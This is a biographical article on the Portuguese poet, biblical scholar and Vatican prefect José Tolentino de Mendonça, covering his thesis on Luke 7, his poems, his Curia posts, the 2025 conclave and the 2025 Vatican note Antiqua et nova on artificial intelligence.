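# José Tolentino de Mendonça: poet, biblical scholar and Vatican prefect

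## From Madeira and Angola to the Catholic University of Portugal, 1965–2018

José Tolentino de Mendonça (born 15 December 1965) is a Portuguese priest, poet and biblical scholar who has been prefect, or head, of the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education since September 2022. He is a cardinal, one of the senior churchmen whom the pope appoints and who elect the next pope if they are under 80. A dicastery is a department, comparable to a ministry, of the Roman Curia, the central administration through which the pope governs the Catholic Church. Mendonça's dicastery deals with culture and with Catholic schools and universities. Gerard O'Connell of the US Jesuit magazine America wrote in 2024 that people in Rome call him "the poet cardinal" because Pope Francis told him "you are the poetry" when he gave him the cardinal's red hat in 2019. For most of his career before 2019, Mendonça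 was an academic who specialised in the New Testament.

### Angola, Madeira and the seminary

*MENDONÇA Card. José Tolentino de*, his official biography from the Holy See Press Office, gives his birthplace as Funchal, the capital of Madeira. *José Tolentino Cardinal Calaça de Mendonça*, his entry in the online database of bishops Catholic-Hierarchy, lists Machico, a smaller town on the island. He was the youngest of five children and about a year old when the family moved to Angola, then a Portuguese colony. He remembers a big family in which he was as much at home at his aunt's table as at his mother's, and African classmates with whom he got on well. But he told America magazine that there were no equal opportunities in colonial Angola, and he now sees some episodes of his childhood as racism.

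Mendonça's childhood home had few books, but his maternal grandmother, who could not read, knew the ballads and legends of Madeira by heart. "She was our library," he says in Il Foglio's *José Tolentino de Mendonça, the cardinal who brought contemporary art back to the Vatican* (2026). As a girl on Madeira, she used to see King Sebastian coming back over the sea. The young king had vanished in battle in 1578, and Portuguese folk tradition long awaited his return. In Angola the visions stopped, which grieved her so much that she asked a priest why. Mendonça thinks colonialism was the barrier, and that she was living in a magical world she could no longer enter.

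Portugal withdrew from Angola in November 1975, when he was nine, and the family left with hundreds of thousands of others and almost nothing to live on. A year later he entered the minor seminary in Funchal, a boarding school for boys who might become priests. He would no longer recommend entering at that age, but the seminary had two huge libraries, and he read everything. The German and Austrian priests who founded it had also set up the island's natural history museum, and they collected minerals and catalogued plants and insects. He told Il Foglio that living there was like living inside a natural history archive. He began publishing poetry as a seminarian, and he traces it to his grandmother's stories combined with this habit of close observation. This is a poet's account of himself, given fifty years later, and should be read as such, though his scholarship does show the same close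 attention to small things.

According to the Vatican, he started at the Catholic University of Portugal in Lisbon in 1986 (the magazine *America* gives 1982) and received his licentiate in theology, a first degree, in 1989. He became a priest of the diocese of Funchal on 28 July 1990. That year he enrolled at the Pontifical Biblical Institute in Rome. In 1992 he received a second licentiate there, in biblical sciences, which was closer to a master's degree. He taught at the Funchal seminary and helped in a parish there before moving to Lisbon in 1995.

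### The thesis on Luke 7

Mendonça earned his doctorate in Lisbon in 2004, *summa cum laude*, with a thesis on fifteen verses of the Gospel of Luke. The Jesuit biblical scholar Jean-Noël Aletti supervised it with José Ornelas de Carvalho.

In Luke 7:36-50, Simon, a Pharisee (a member of a Jewish movement strict about ritual purity), has invited Jesus to dinner. A woman known in the city as a sinner comes in with an alabaster jar of perfume. She stands behind Jesus, weeps on his feet, dries them with her hair, kisses them and pours the perfume over them. Simon thinks to himself that a prophet would know what sort of woman was touching him. Jesus answers with a parable. Two men owed a lender money, one 500 denarii and the other 50 (a denarius was about a day's pay). Neither could repay, so the lender forgave both debts. Jesus asks which man will love the lender more, and Simon supposes it will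 be the one who was forgiven more. Jesus then compares Simon's welcome with the woman's, tells her that her sins are forgiven, and sends her away in peace, while the other guests wonder who he is to forgive sins.

In the parable, forgiveness comes first and love follows from it, but in verse 47 Jesus seems to reverse the order when he says that the woman's many sins are forgiven "because she loved much". Summarising the thesis in *A construção de Jesus*, Mendonça (2006) recalls that Catholics and Protestants fought over this until the early twentieth century. Catholics wanted the verse as proof that absolution requires perfect contrition, while Protestants insisted that only faith could be the true cause of forgiveness. Some later scholars attributed the clash to Luke's imperfect joining of two traditions. Others chose one line and argued the other away, or decided that the passage depends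 on its ambiguity. Mendonça objects that nearly all of them isolated a verse or half a verse at the point of tension and tried to make it the key to everything else.

His alternative was narrative exegesis. Exegesis is the close scholarly interpretation of a text, here the Bible, and much modern exegesis is historical work on a passage's sources and the stages by which it grew. A narrative exegete takes the passage as it stands and studies how it works on a reader, looking at who tells the story, what the teller holds back, the order in which the facts come out, and how much space each character gets. Mendonça separates the events, the discourse that recounts them, and the act of recounting. Similar events can therefore make quite different stories, so he does not treat Luke's dinner as one more version of the anointing scenes in Matthew, Mark and John, though he grants that the resemblances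 are obvious.

This narrative approach was not new in 2004, as Mendonça acknowledged. In an earlier presentation of the dissertation, *O fascínio do contraste na narração lucana*, Mendonça (2005) refers back to a 1973 issue of the journal *Concilium*. In it, Johann Baptist Metz and Harald Weinrich asked theologians to take storytelling seriously again, since Jesus told stories and his followers formed a community that retold them. Aletti had already read the whole Gospel of Luke this way in 1989. Mendonça therefore took a single episode and tried to measure what it adds to the Gospel's overall portrait of Jesus.

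Mendonça divides Luke 7:36–50 into action (verses 36–38), reaction (39–47) and outcome (48–50). Luke brings Jesus into the house and seats him at the table in about eight Greek words, then spends two long verses on the woman's actions without explaining them. A first-time reader will put the short opening down to economy until verses 44–46, when Jesus lists what his host failed to offer (water for his feet, a kiss, oil for his head) and the omission becomes clear. The best discussion of this is in *O espaço como categoria cristológica em Lc 7, 36-50* (Mendonça, 2003), an article from his thesis work, where he describes the account as stitched together with silences that come to light one by one.

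Simon's reaction begins as a private worry about touch. Under the purity rules in the Book of Numbers, whatever an unclean person touches becomes unclean, so in his view the woman has contaminated his guest, who has not even noticed. Jesus replies to this unspoken thought, and the reader, who knows what Simon was thinking, sees Jesus show the kind of knowledge that Simon has just decided he lacks.

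Mendonça follows the Italian exegete Vittorio Fusco, who considered the parable of the two debtors the clearest example of a parable used as argument. Jesus tells it to a named person, questions him, gets an answer and applies the answer. Simon judges the two debtors before he learns that he is one of them. Jesus then turns to the woman while still speaking to Simon and asks, "Do you see this woman?" Host and intruder had been in separate parts of the scene until then, but now Simon has to look at her and at himself beside her.

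Mendonça discusses the perfume at length because it is the only object in the episode that Luke describes. In the other Gospels the bystanders quarrel about the waste, but in Luke nobody mentions the perfume until Jesus does. Jesus notices what the woman brought, while Simon sees a sinner. The German scholar Heinrich Schlier thought the contrast lay in the quality of the oil, since she brought costly myrrh and Simon did not offer even ordinary oil. Mendonça thinks it lies in the gesture, which seems right because Jesus mentions her tears and kisses alongside the perfume.

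Some of his close reading infers too much from individual words. The woman stands "behind" Jesus, and Mendonça notes that Luke uses this Greek word only six more times, mostly in sayings about following Jesus as a disciple. He infers that she has become a kind of follower. But in one of those sayings, about the ploughman who looks back, the word refers to what a disciple must leave alone, and another warns against following impostors. So few uses, with such different implications, are weak evidence for his reading. Jesus was also reclining at table, so there were few other places she could stand to reach his feet.

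Mendonça's larger claim, that the episode is really about Jesus rather than the sinner or the Pharisee, is stronger. He points to how the question changes. Simon had wondered whether Jesus was a prophet, but by the end the guests are asking, "Who is this who even forgives sins?" Mendonça sets this against the plan of the whole Gospel. In the first three chapters, voices of unquestionable authority declare that Jesus is the Son of God and Messiah. From chapter 4 onwards, the reader has to work out who he is again from hints, denials and half-right guesses. Teacher, prophet and king are all provisional titles that are later corrected. Healing the blind and encouraging sympathy for the poor had made Jesus look like a divine benefactor, and few objected to that. His dealings with sinners made him unacceptable, and the dinner shows this break.

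The title uses "construction" in this sense, not to mean invention. Mendonça writes in the English abstract that the study leaves aside the priority of the historical Jesus and examines how Luke's art of narration brings Jesus to light. He calls the result a "narrative Christology", Christology being the part of theology concerned with who Christ is. The study does not establish whether the dinner took place.

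Mendonça's thesis avoids the dispute over verse 47 by arguing that Luke's narrator has no interest in when or why the woman was forgiven, and that sin and forgiveness make sense only within the encounter as a whole. He may be right, but the verse still contains the word "because", and the thesis doesn't resolve whether the woman's love led to her forgiveness or resulted from it. Mendonça had dismissed the scholars who found the key to the passage in its shifting meanings, but he ends up closer to them than he admits. He does explain, as the earlier scholars in the dispute did not, why Luke would put the forgiveness of sins into a story about bad hospitality.

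The thesis was published as a book, also called *A construção de Jesus*, in October 2004 and won the Portuguese PEN Club's essay prize for that year, an unusual honour for a doctorate in exegesis. In *Recensiones* (2018), a review of the Spanish edition in the journal *Estudios Eclesiásticos*, Juan Antonio Marcos called it a serious study that also serves a wide readership, and its author an emerging and creative professor. He admired how a close reading of a Gospel fragment leads to a "universal and open" portrait of Jesus. His review is warm but mostly summary, and it does not test the reading against rival interpretations. Maria Nisii's *Sulla «moda» del narrare* (2017), a ten-page essay on the "fashion" for narrative, takes the Italian edition as its starting point. Pedro Rubens Ferreira Oliveira's *O Verbo se fez poesia* (2020) gives the fullest account, chapter by chapter, and is full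 of praise, but Oliveira also wrote the preface to the Brazilian edition and was rector of the university that co-published it. Paulist Press presents the English version, *Jesus and the Woman*, as spiritual reading, with a description focused on consolation and mercy.

### Lisbon, New York and Brazil

He wrote the thesis alongside other jobs. He was chaplain of the Catholic University for five years from 1995, and in 2001 he went to Rome for two years as rector of the Pontifical Portuguese College. After his doctorate he became professor of New Testament and aesthetic theology in Lisbon, a post the Holy See Press Office dates from 2004 to 2018. Aesthetic theology treats beauty and the arts as ways to know God. The post suited his interest in literature, as he had quoted Italo Calvino and Roland Barthes in an article on Greek prepositions.

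He also edited the faculty's journal, *Didaskalia*, from 2005 to 2012. The bibliography in the Arquivo e Biblioteca da Madeira's *José Tolentino Mendonça* (2019) lists six of his articles in it, four from his years as editor, including a study of the characters in Luke's Galilean chapters and a critical dialogue, in English, with the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's reading of Saint Paul. This is a respectable output but a rather local one, since much of his technical work appeared in his own faculty's journal.

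Outside the university, he directed the National Secretariat for the Pastoral Care of Culture from 2004 to 2014, according to the Academia das Ciências de Lisboa's *José Tolentino de Mendonça* (2025). The Portuguese bishops deal with writers, artists and the wider cultural world through this office. In 2010 he also took charge of a Lisbon chapel, and in 2011 Pope Benedict XVI made him a consultor, or outside adviser, to the Vatican's council for culture. His later work in Rome followed more obviously from these posts than from his study of Luke.

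He spent the academic year 2011–12 at New York University's Straus Institute for the Advanced Study of Law and Justice, researching religion and public reason, roughly the kinds of argument that citizens of different faiths, or of none, can fairly offer one another in politics. While there, he followed the traces of Dorothy Day, the Catholic activist who lived among New York's poor. He later told the magazine America that she had shown him a social Christianity, as opposed to one content with cultural power, and he also remembered the loneliness in the city's streets.

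On his return he became vice-rector of the Catholic University, a post he held until 2018. He also ran its centre for the study of religions and cultures from 2012 to 2017 and, according to Georgetown University's *José Tolentino de Mendonça*, served as dean of theology. He was often in Brazil in these years. He had first lectured in Recife in 2008, and he taught as a visitor there, in Rio de Janeiro and at the Jesuit faculty in Belo Horizonte. When the Brazilian edition of *A leitura infinita*, his book on interpreting the Bible, came out in 2015, he toured six cities with it. The students impressed him with how easily they set a contemporary philosopher beside a Father of the Church, one of the theologians of the first Christian centuries. He had seldom met that ease in Europe. He was still teaching in Lisbon in 2018 when Pope Francis called him to Rome.

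## The poems, the essays and the Pessoa Prize

Mendonça had been publishing poetry for twenty-eight years when Pope Francis called him to Rome. His first book, *Os dias contados* ("Numbered Days"), came out in Funchal in 1990, the year he became a priest. He signs his literary work José Tolentino Mendonça, without the "de". He credits his writing partly to a schoolteacher, as well as to his grandmother's stories and the seminary's natural history. Soon after his family came back from Angola, the teacher sent her class into the school garden to collect leaves and write about them. He had known only the two African seasons, and he picked the wrong leaf. "It was my first autumn," he told Il Foglio. She encouraged his writing, and they are still friends. In September 2026 he warned that artificial intelligence could make people forget the human value of stories, according to Comunidade Cultura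 e Arte's *Tolentino alerta que inteligência artificial pode fazer esquecer o valor humano* (2026).

### The poems

His second book came seven years after the first and was one of four he published in four years: *Longe não sabia* (1997), *A que distância deixaste o coração* (1998), *Baldios* (1999) and *De igual para igual* (2000). After two more books, he collected all seven in 2006 as *A noite abre os meus olhos* ("The Night Opens My Eyes"). He has kept enlarging the volume, and the fourth edition, from 2021, contains eleven books.

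The Brazilian theologian Marcio Cappelli (2022), in *Nenhum nome serve para dizer o fogo*, connects that title with the dark night of St John of the Cross, the sixteenth-century Spanish mystic. He is probably right, but the title may also allude to the Smiths' song "This Night Has Opened My Eyes". Mendonça's poem "Grafito" lists things a poem may contain, including a Smiths record, a civil war and poisons to keep out of reach.

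The first poem in Mendonça's first book is "A infância de Herberto Helder" ("The Childhood of Herberto Helder"). Helder, a major Portuguese poet thirty-five years his senior, also came from Madeira. The poem opens "No princípio era a ilha", "In the beginning was the island", where John's Gospel has "the Word". Mendonça then concedes, as something people say, that the Spirit of God embraced the waters. In Genesis the Spirit moves over the waters before there is any dry land, but Mendonça puts the land first. A child lies on the ground looking at the stars, unaware that these bodies of fire could be dangerous, and maps them with marbles on the grass. In those days one could still find God in the *baldios*, patches of common or waste ground. The poem ends "This was before learning algebra."

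The lines are short and unpunctuated, with no rhyme or regular metre. Three stanzas begin "Nesse tempo" ("at that time"), which is very close to "Naquele tempo", the phrase that opens the Gospel reading at Mass in Portuguese. Cappelli points out that one line break makes the word "now" belong to two sentences, so either a poem can now shake the order of the universe or the speaker now believes that it can. He takes algebra to mean every system that offers final knowledge, including metaphysical theology. Mendonça had finished a theology degree the year before, which makes this broad reading of a school subject more likely than it first sounds.

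A woman in "The Purest Presence" (1998) comes from the Book of Revelation, where she appears as a great sign in heaven, clothed with the sun and with the moon under her feet. Mendonça has her walk on the treetops and ask, in Richard Zenith's translation, "how far away from common speech did you leave your heart?" The poem then lists ordinary things: lilies gone from the public garden, supermarket bags expanding in a drawer, a dry-cleaning stub with a "don't forget" attached, and people's dread of running into acquaintances whose names they no longer know. Then she asks again. Zenith repeats her question word for word, but in the Portuguese she drops "from common speech" and asks only how far away you left your heart. This shorter question gave the 1998 book its title.

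*The Rubbish of the World* (2005) is a poem about prayer. Mendonça has friends who pray to Simone Weil, the French philosopher who was drawn to Catholicism but stayed outside the Church for most or all of her life, and he has long paid attention to the American novelist Flannery O'Connor. He thinks praying must be like talking to someone who is asleep. In the poem, those who pray are beggars who rummage in emptiness until it catches fire inside them. St Paul "explains it" in the First Letter to the Corinthians, in a line that O'Connor kept by her bed: "we are the rubbish of the world to this very day". Mendonça's word, *esterco*, means dung and is stronger than Zenith's "rubbish".

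In the letter, Paul is describing how the world treats the apostles, not prayer. As an exegete, Mendonça had complained about scholars who isolate half a verse and make it explain everything else, and he does more or less the same in this poem. It works because he presents the verse as something O'Connor needed at night, not as a commentary on Corinthians. But the poem relies rather heavily on its famous names.

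*A papoila e o monge* ("The Poppy and the Monk", 2013) came out of a journey to Japan and consists of haiku or near-haiku. *Il papavero e il monaco*, an article in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, traces the book's form to Jack Kerouac and the Beat poets, who kept the short lines of the haiku but dropped the fixed count of five, seven and five syllables. Mendonça had written short poems before. *Calle Principe 25*, from 1999, has only eight lines. It lists large things that people lose without warning, then contrasts them with the years it takes "to forget someone who merely looked at us".

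*Teoria da fronteira* ("Theory of the Border", 2017) is more political. One poem is called "Lampedusa", after the Italian island where many migrants from Africa land, and the book's three parts are titled "The Border", "Sans papiers" and "Right of Flight", according to the Portuguese radio station Antena 2. A 2023 Italian volume combines the book with *A estrada branca* (2005). In his review of that volume, *José Tolentino Mendonça. Estranei alla terra*, Italo Rosato (2023) quotes a poem in which the angels of Yahweh will always be illegal migrants. They fill the first buses into town, read the free newspapers and wait in a sublet room in the suburbs for the sea to split again, as it did for Moses. Nowadays, Mendonça adds, an exodus requires a stack of documents. This is probably his plainest use of the Bible, and the joke about paperwork keeps it from being preachy.

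Mendonça sets out his own theory of poetry in a 2020 essay, *Creio na nudez da minha vida* ("I Believe in the Nakedness of My Life"), which Cappelli summarises. It starts from Paul's Letter to the Philippians, where Christ "emptied himself" to become human. Mendonça takes nakedness as the sign of that emptying and argues that poets and mystics do similar work, since both strip away ornament to get at life as it is. He calls both poetry and mysticism spiritual exercises, a term that St Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, used for a set course of prayer and self-examination. In his seven-line poem "Exercícios espirituais" (2017), Mendonça instead proposes half a dozen steps with a blindfold on, risking "the infinite fall" rather than the usual stumbles.

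### The column and the retreat

In February 2018, the year after he published that poem, he preached the spiritual exercises to the pope at the Roman Curia's Lenten retreat in Ariccia, in the hills outside Rome. He had first met Francis in November 2017, at a plenary meeting of the Vatican's council for culture, but had only been able to greet him. Soon afterwards, to his complete surprise, Francis asked him to lead the retreat. He told O'Connell that their first real conversation happened there. The talks became a book, *Elogio da sede* ("In Praise of Thirst"), with a preface by Francis.

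The argument starts from John's Gospel, where Jesus asks a Samaritan woman at a well for a drink and later says "I thirst" on the cross. Thirst therefore runs in both directions, as in the English edition's subtitle, *Our Desire for God, God's Desire for Us*. Mendonça thinks that this desire, unlike a physical need for water, can't be satisfied, and that a believer who feels it should stay with it and learn from it instead of hurrying to end it. Speaking to Il Foglio about his childhood longing for books, he said that "desire isn't satisfied, it expands". Samuel Dimas, in *A poética do silêncio e da sede de Deus*, also finds this thirst in the poems, where a bare silence answers it rather than an overwhelming intervention from God.

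A desire for God that nothing ever satisfies is hard to distinguish from a desire that has no object, and an atheist could accept most of Mendonça's description. His answer to this difficulty depends on the second half of the subtitle, God's thirst for people. He takes that idea from scripture and does not argue for it independently, which he hardly needed to do before an audience of cardinals.

More unusually for a Curia retreat, he drew on the Portuguese modernist Fernando Pessoa, who wrote under dozens of invented names, the Brazilian novelist Clarice Lispector, the critic Roland Barthes and the psychoanalyst Françoise Dolto. He said writers are sometimes important spiritual masters. He also told the Curia that priests should go to the cinema. When O'Connell asked him why, he replied that a priest "must be an expert in humanity" and that everyone's experience is limited, so films and novels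 let him listen to lives very unlike his. He traced the habit to an outing with his fellow seminarians to see *Rocco and His Brothers*, Luchino Visconti's film about a southern Italian family that falls apart in the industrial north. They discussed it afterwards, and he learned not to keep spirituality, poetry and travel books separate.

He had been writing for a general public on the same principle for years. His column in Expresso, a secular Portuguese weekly, is called "Que coisa são as nuvens" ("What Are Clouds?"), after a short film by the Italian director and poet Pier Paolo Pasolini. In the film, two puppets thrown onto a rubbish dump are amazed to see clouds for the first time. When Mendonça collected the columns as a book in 2015, he named its three sections after other Pasolini films. Pasolini was a Marxist and an unbeliever who made one of the most admired films about Jesus. Iara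 Biderman's *O jogo inocente e perigoso da poesia* (2026) lists him among the five contemporary artists Mendonça most admires. Rosato attributes the attraction to Pasolini's ability to identify with people at the bottom of society. Mendonça's book won the Portuguese Writers' Association's prize for newspaper columns. Other winners include the novelists Lídia Jorge and José Eduardo Agualusa, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *Dulce Maria Cardoso wins the Grand Prize for Chronicle and Literary Dispersals*.

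He has continued to write while holding Vatican office. *Introdução à pintura rupestre* ("Introduction to Cave Painting") came out in 2021, when he was already a cardinal, and *O centro da terra* ("The Centre of the Earth") in 2024. He told O'Connell that he feels a duty to keep writing, and compared poetry to the corner of the friars' vegetable garden that St Francis wanted kept for flowers.

### Prizes and critics

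The Pessoa Prize honours a Portuguese person each year for outstanding work in culture or science. According to *Prémio Pessoa*, a page on the literary site Escritas, Expresso and the bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos founded it in 1987. The Biblioteca Municipal de Coimbra (2025) lists the 2025 prize at €70,000. The jury chose Mendonça for the 37th edition on 14 December 2023. It called him "one of the fundamental voices of contemporary Portuguese and European poetry", a phrase his old university repeated in *D. Tolentino Mendonça wins Pessoa Award 2023*. At the ceremony in Lisbon on 19 June 2024, President Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa also gave him the Grand Cross of the Order of Saint James of the Sword.

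The Eduardo Lourenço Prize followed in 2025. It is worth €7,500 and rewards work on culture, citizenship and cooperation between Portugal and Spain. RTP Madeira (2025) reported that the jury, drawn largely from the universities of Coimbra and Salamanca, praised him as a thinker of dialogue whose work teaches that the border is "a mystery of encounter". He had earlier won the City of Lisbon poetry prize (1998), the Inês de Castro Foundation's award (2009) and the Teixeira de Pascoaes prize for his collected poems (2016). In March 2024, Lisbon's city council voted to award him its Medal of Honour, which the mayor, Carlos Moedas (2026), described in *Tolentino Mendonça* as the city's thank-you.

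Prize citations are a poor guide to the poems, and the Pessoa jury's needs particular care because Expresso, which runs the prize, also publishes Mendonça's column. Praise from other poets is better evidence. Eugénio de Andrade, one of the leading Portuguese poets of the last century, admired a poetry that "prefers poverty to luxury, simplicity to complication" and felt it was close to his own. Zenith, in an essay for Poetry International, thinks Mendonça starker and more ascetic than Andrade, and describes God in the poems as "perhaps more a search than a certainty". The critic José Augusto Mourão went further in a passage that Cappelli quotes, telling readers not to look for any theological insight in the poems and pointing to one where God does not appear and people hear only "his voice of ash".

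Mourão overstates his case, because a reader who knows no theology will miss much of what happens in "A infância de Herberto Helder". But he and Cappelli are right to resist the label "religious poet", since the poems rarely settle a doctrinal question and often present God as inaccessible.

Outright hostile criticism is hard to find, perhaps because there is little criticism at all. Cappelli wrote in 2022 that the critical literature was still small, especially in Brazil, and much of it comes from theologians at Catholic universities. Cappelli concedes that a reader could mistake the loose versification for carelessness, though he defends its music.

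Rosato, writing in the Italian cultural magazine Doppiozero, has the most substantial reservation. He says that listening and waiting for a revelation within the material world is not an original programme for a poet, and lists Eliot, Celan, Ungaretti and Montale among those who followed it earlier. Such a programme, he says, can lead to good, mediocre or insignificant poems, but he finds Mendonça's "very often extraordinary". His best evidence is a poem about children who go to the beach on Sundays and bring home dry branches and other small finds for the kitchen table. One week the enchantment has gone, and they notice that the precious landscape has a chipped edge and a missing handle. None of them mentions it, but they have already decided to have a picnic in the country the next week.

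## The Vatican offices, and how AI became part of them

### The archive and the library

Pope Francis brought Mendonça to Rome a few months after the Lenten retreat. On 26 June 2018 he appointed him Archivist and Librarian of the Holy Roman Church, the official responsible for the Vatican Apostolic Archive and the Vatican Apostolic Library. The post also made him an archbishop. A Catholic bishop must have a diocese, so Francis assigned him Suava, which survives only as a title. Cardinal Manuel Clemente, the patriarch of Lisbon, ordained him bishop in Lisbon on 28 July. Mendonça chose "Consider the lilies of the field", from the Sermon on the Mount, as his motto. He began work on 1 September, according to the Holy See Press Office. Francis visited both institutions that December.

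The archive has about 85 kilometres of shelving, and the library about 80,000 manuscripts. Each has its own prefect, who runs it day to day, while the archivist and librarian oversees and represents both. The job suited Tolentino de Mendonça, who had read his way through two seminary libraries, but it gave him little say in Church policy.

In his second year, on 2 March 2020, the archive opened its records of the papacy of Pius XII (1939–58) to researchers. Historians had wanted access for decades, chiefly to learn what the wartime pope knew about the Holocaust and why he did not condemn it more openly. Mendonça helped present the opening to the press that February, alongside the archive's prefect, Bishop Sergio Pagano. He can otherwise take little credit for it, since archivists had started preparing the papers in 2006, under Benedict XVI, and Francis made the decision and announced it in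 2019. The opening does not appear in Mendonça's official biography.

By then he was a cardinal. Francis announced on 1 September 2019 that he would make Mendonça and twelve others cardinals. Mendonça was celebrating Mass in a small chapel in Lisbon and heard the news from others afterwards. He said in an interview, quoted in the Trenton Monitor's *Vatican archivist, award-winning poet, to be made a cardinal*, that the news reminded him of Jesus' command to "look for the last place". Francis created him a cardinal on 5 October. He was 53 and can vote in papal elections until December 2045.

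### Prefect, and a pavilion in a prison

In 2022 Francis reorganised the Curia and merged the Congregation for Catholic Education with the Pontifical Council for Culture. On 26 September he put Mendonça in charge of the new Dicastery for Culture and Education. Mendonça already knew the culture side well. He had been an adviser to the council for culture and had worked closely with its head, Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, according to the National Catholic Reporter's *Papal front-runner*. Colleagues told the paper that he works long hours and expects the same of his staff. One Vatican official thought his standards would be ideal for "whipping the rest of the Roman Curia into shape".

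At a meeting of artists in Rome in 2023, Mendonça explained what he wanted from the culture half of his job. At 14 he had come across Herberto Helder's view that God was dead because Catholicism no longer inspired poetry, music or painting. He told the artists that this eventually drew him to the priesthood, and that a Christianity unable to produce new words and images would be dead. This is also a practical problem for a prefect, since the Church has to find living artists, many of them unbelievers, and give them worthwhile work.

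The Holy See's pavilion at the 2024 Venice Biennale, the international art exhibition, was his most striking attempt. As commissioner, he was responsible for the pavilion, but he left the choice of works to the curators Chiara Parisi and Bruno Racine. They put the pavilion in an active women's prison on the island of Giudecca. Visitors handed in their phones at the entrance, and prisoners showed them round. Maurizio Cattelan installed an enormous picture of the soles of two dirty feet on the front of the prison chapel. He was a bold choice for the Vatican, as his best-known sculpture shows Pope John Paul II knocked down by a meteorite. Francis became the first pope to visit the Biennale when he came on 28 April 2024.

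Bringing art lovers into a prison could easily have put the inmates on display. Having the inmates lead the tours reduced that danger, though they still had to stay in the prison when the visitors left. The policy behind the pavilion followed quite directly from Mendonça's poems, in which he gives sacred roles to migrants and beggars.

### The 2025 conclave

Francis died on 21 April 2025. Heads of dicasteries lose their posts when a pope dies, and Catholic-Hierarchy lists Mendonça's as ending that day. He was one of the cardinals who would elect the next pope, and some journalists thought he might be chosen.

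Part of the case for electing him pope was that he might draw votes from several groups. Christopher White argued in the National Catholic Reporter that Italian cardinals knew his books, Brazilian cardinals knew him from his teaching in Brazil, and he was close to the Community of Sant'Egidio, an influential Catholic lay movement based in Rome. The main obstacle was his age, because he was 59 and some cardinals were wary of a papacy that could last decades. Vatican officials and commentators told White that Tolentino de Mendonça's turn might come at the next conclave.

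Conservatives had other worries, some dating from the retreat. In February 2018 the traditionalist blog TradCatKnight, in *Lenten Retreat Master Wants to “Free” the Church From Its Dogma*, repeated a complaint by the Italian agency Corrispondenza Romana that he was "a fan" of Teresa Forcades, a Catalan nun and feminist theologian. The charge is thin, since admiring a theologian does not commit anyone to all of her opinions, and Mendonça also admires the Marxist Pasolini. His views on the decisions of Francis that most divided the Church would have been more useful to know. But the conservative Spanish site InfoVaticana, in *Cardenal José Tolentino de Mendonça*, reports finding no dated statement from him on either *Fiducia supplicans*, the 2023 declaration that allowed priests to bless same-sex couples, or *Traditionis custodes*, the 2021 restriction of the old Latin Mass.

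He had been more open about how the Church should treat people. In a 2022 interview quoted in McLellan's *The Portuguese poet that could become pope*, he said that "nobody can be excluded from the love and mercy of Christ", and he named remarried and homosexual people. Totaro's *The papal succession* accordingly listed him among the progressives. The remark is also the closest thing to a reply to his critics, although he made it three years before the conclave and was not answering them. He asked for listening, welcome and mercy but did not call for a change in doctrine. His defenders could add that in June 2024 Francis made him a member of the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which guards orthodoxy, though that would hardly reassure anyone whose real quarrel was with Francis.

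The cardinals elected an American, Robert Prevost, on 8 May 2025, and he became Leo XIV. Ballots are secret, so nobody outside the conclave knows whether Mendonça was ever a serious contender. On 9 May Leo asked the heads of all the Curia's departments to carry on for the time being. This returned Mendonça to his post but was not a judgement on him. He was still prefect in December 2026.

### How AI reached his desk

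Mendonça inherited the council for culture's work on artificial intelligence. For some years before the merger, the council had held the Minerva Dialogues, private meetings in Rome at which technology executives, scientists and engineers talk with theologians and philosophers. Bishop Paul Tighe, an Irishman who had earlier worked in the Vatican's communications office, was central to them. He became secretary of the new dicastery's culture section, ranking second to Mendonça there, and brought his contacts in the technology industry with him.

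The merged dicastery was also responsible for Catholic schools and universities, so it had to consider what students would do with AI, which a council for culture could treat as only a subject for discussion. It could also call on scholars, including an AI research group at its Centre for Digital Culture that published *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, a book of theological and ethical studies, in 2024.

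The Minerva Dialogues are separate from the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a project of the Pontifical Academy for Life, though press reports sometimes confuse the two. The Rome Call is a public list of principles, including transparency and impartiality, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign it in February 2020. The Minerva Dialogues are closed discussions and have no statement for participants to sign. Mendonça was still in charge of the library and archive when the academy launched the Rome Call, and his future dicastery did not run it.

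The talks did have some effect on Church teaching. Francis received the participants in March 2023 and urged them to judge new technologies by whether they respect the dignity of every man and woman. Less than two years later, *Antiqua et nova* ("Ancient and new"), the Vatican's longest statement on AI up to that time, repeated that sentence as its main ethical test.

### *Antiqua et nova*

Mendonça's dicastery issued *Antiqua et nova* jointly with the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. Francis approved it on 14 January 2025, and it came out on 28 January, the feast of St Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian it draws on most. The Spanish text of the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) carries the signatures of Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the prefect for doctrine, and Mendonça, along with those of their secretaries, Armando Matteo and Tighe.

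Mendonça's signature on the note does not show that he wrote any of it. The passage on craftsmen, friends and the need for poetry takes its line that "poetry and love are necessary to save our humanity" from Francis's encyclical *Dilexit nos*, published three months earlier, although the passage may sound like Mendonça, the poet among the four signatories. His dicastery's contribution is easier to trace than his own, because a footnote refers readers to about a hundred pages of the research group's book for the philosophical and theological groundwork.

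The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* begins its argument with the word "intelligence". According to the document, AI researchers use the word functionally, counting a system as intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it produces them. In the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Applied to human beings, the word refers to something that belongs to the whole person. The two dicasteries accept that machines can match or outdo people at many tasks, but they deny that this amounts to thinking.

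To explain what AI lacks, the dicasteries draw on Aquinas, who distinguished reasoning step by step (*ratio*) from the direct grasp of a truth (*intellectus*). In people, both depend on a body. A child's understanding grows with its senses, its feelings and its experience of other people, and an adult can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. Human understanding also depends on relationships, because people learn with and through others. A machine trained on records of such experiences has not had them. The dicasteries conclude that AI is better understood as a product of human intelligence than as an artificial form of it.

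Much of the practical advice follows from this. Only a human being can be a moral agent, so people must remain responsible for decisions made with AI, including those who only use the system. Nobody should pass a machine off as a person. Children who get used to chatbots may start to treat human relationships as transactions and see teachers only as sources of information. The last point falls within the remit of Mendonça's department.

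Some of the description was already out of date in January 2025. The dicasteries say present AI systems are typically "narrow", meaning built for one limited function, although general-purpose chatbots had been in wide use for two years. They also write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which is an odd qualification because they maintain elsewhere that AI's limits are inherent.

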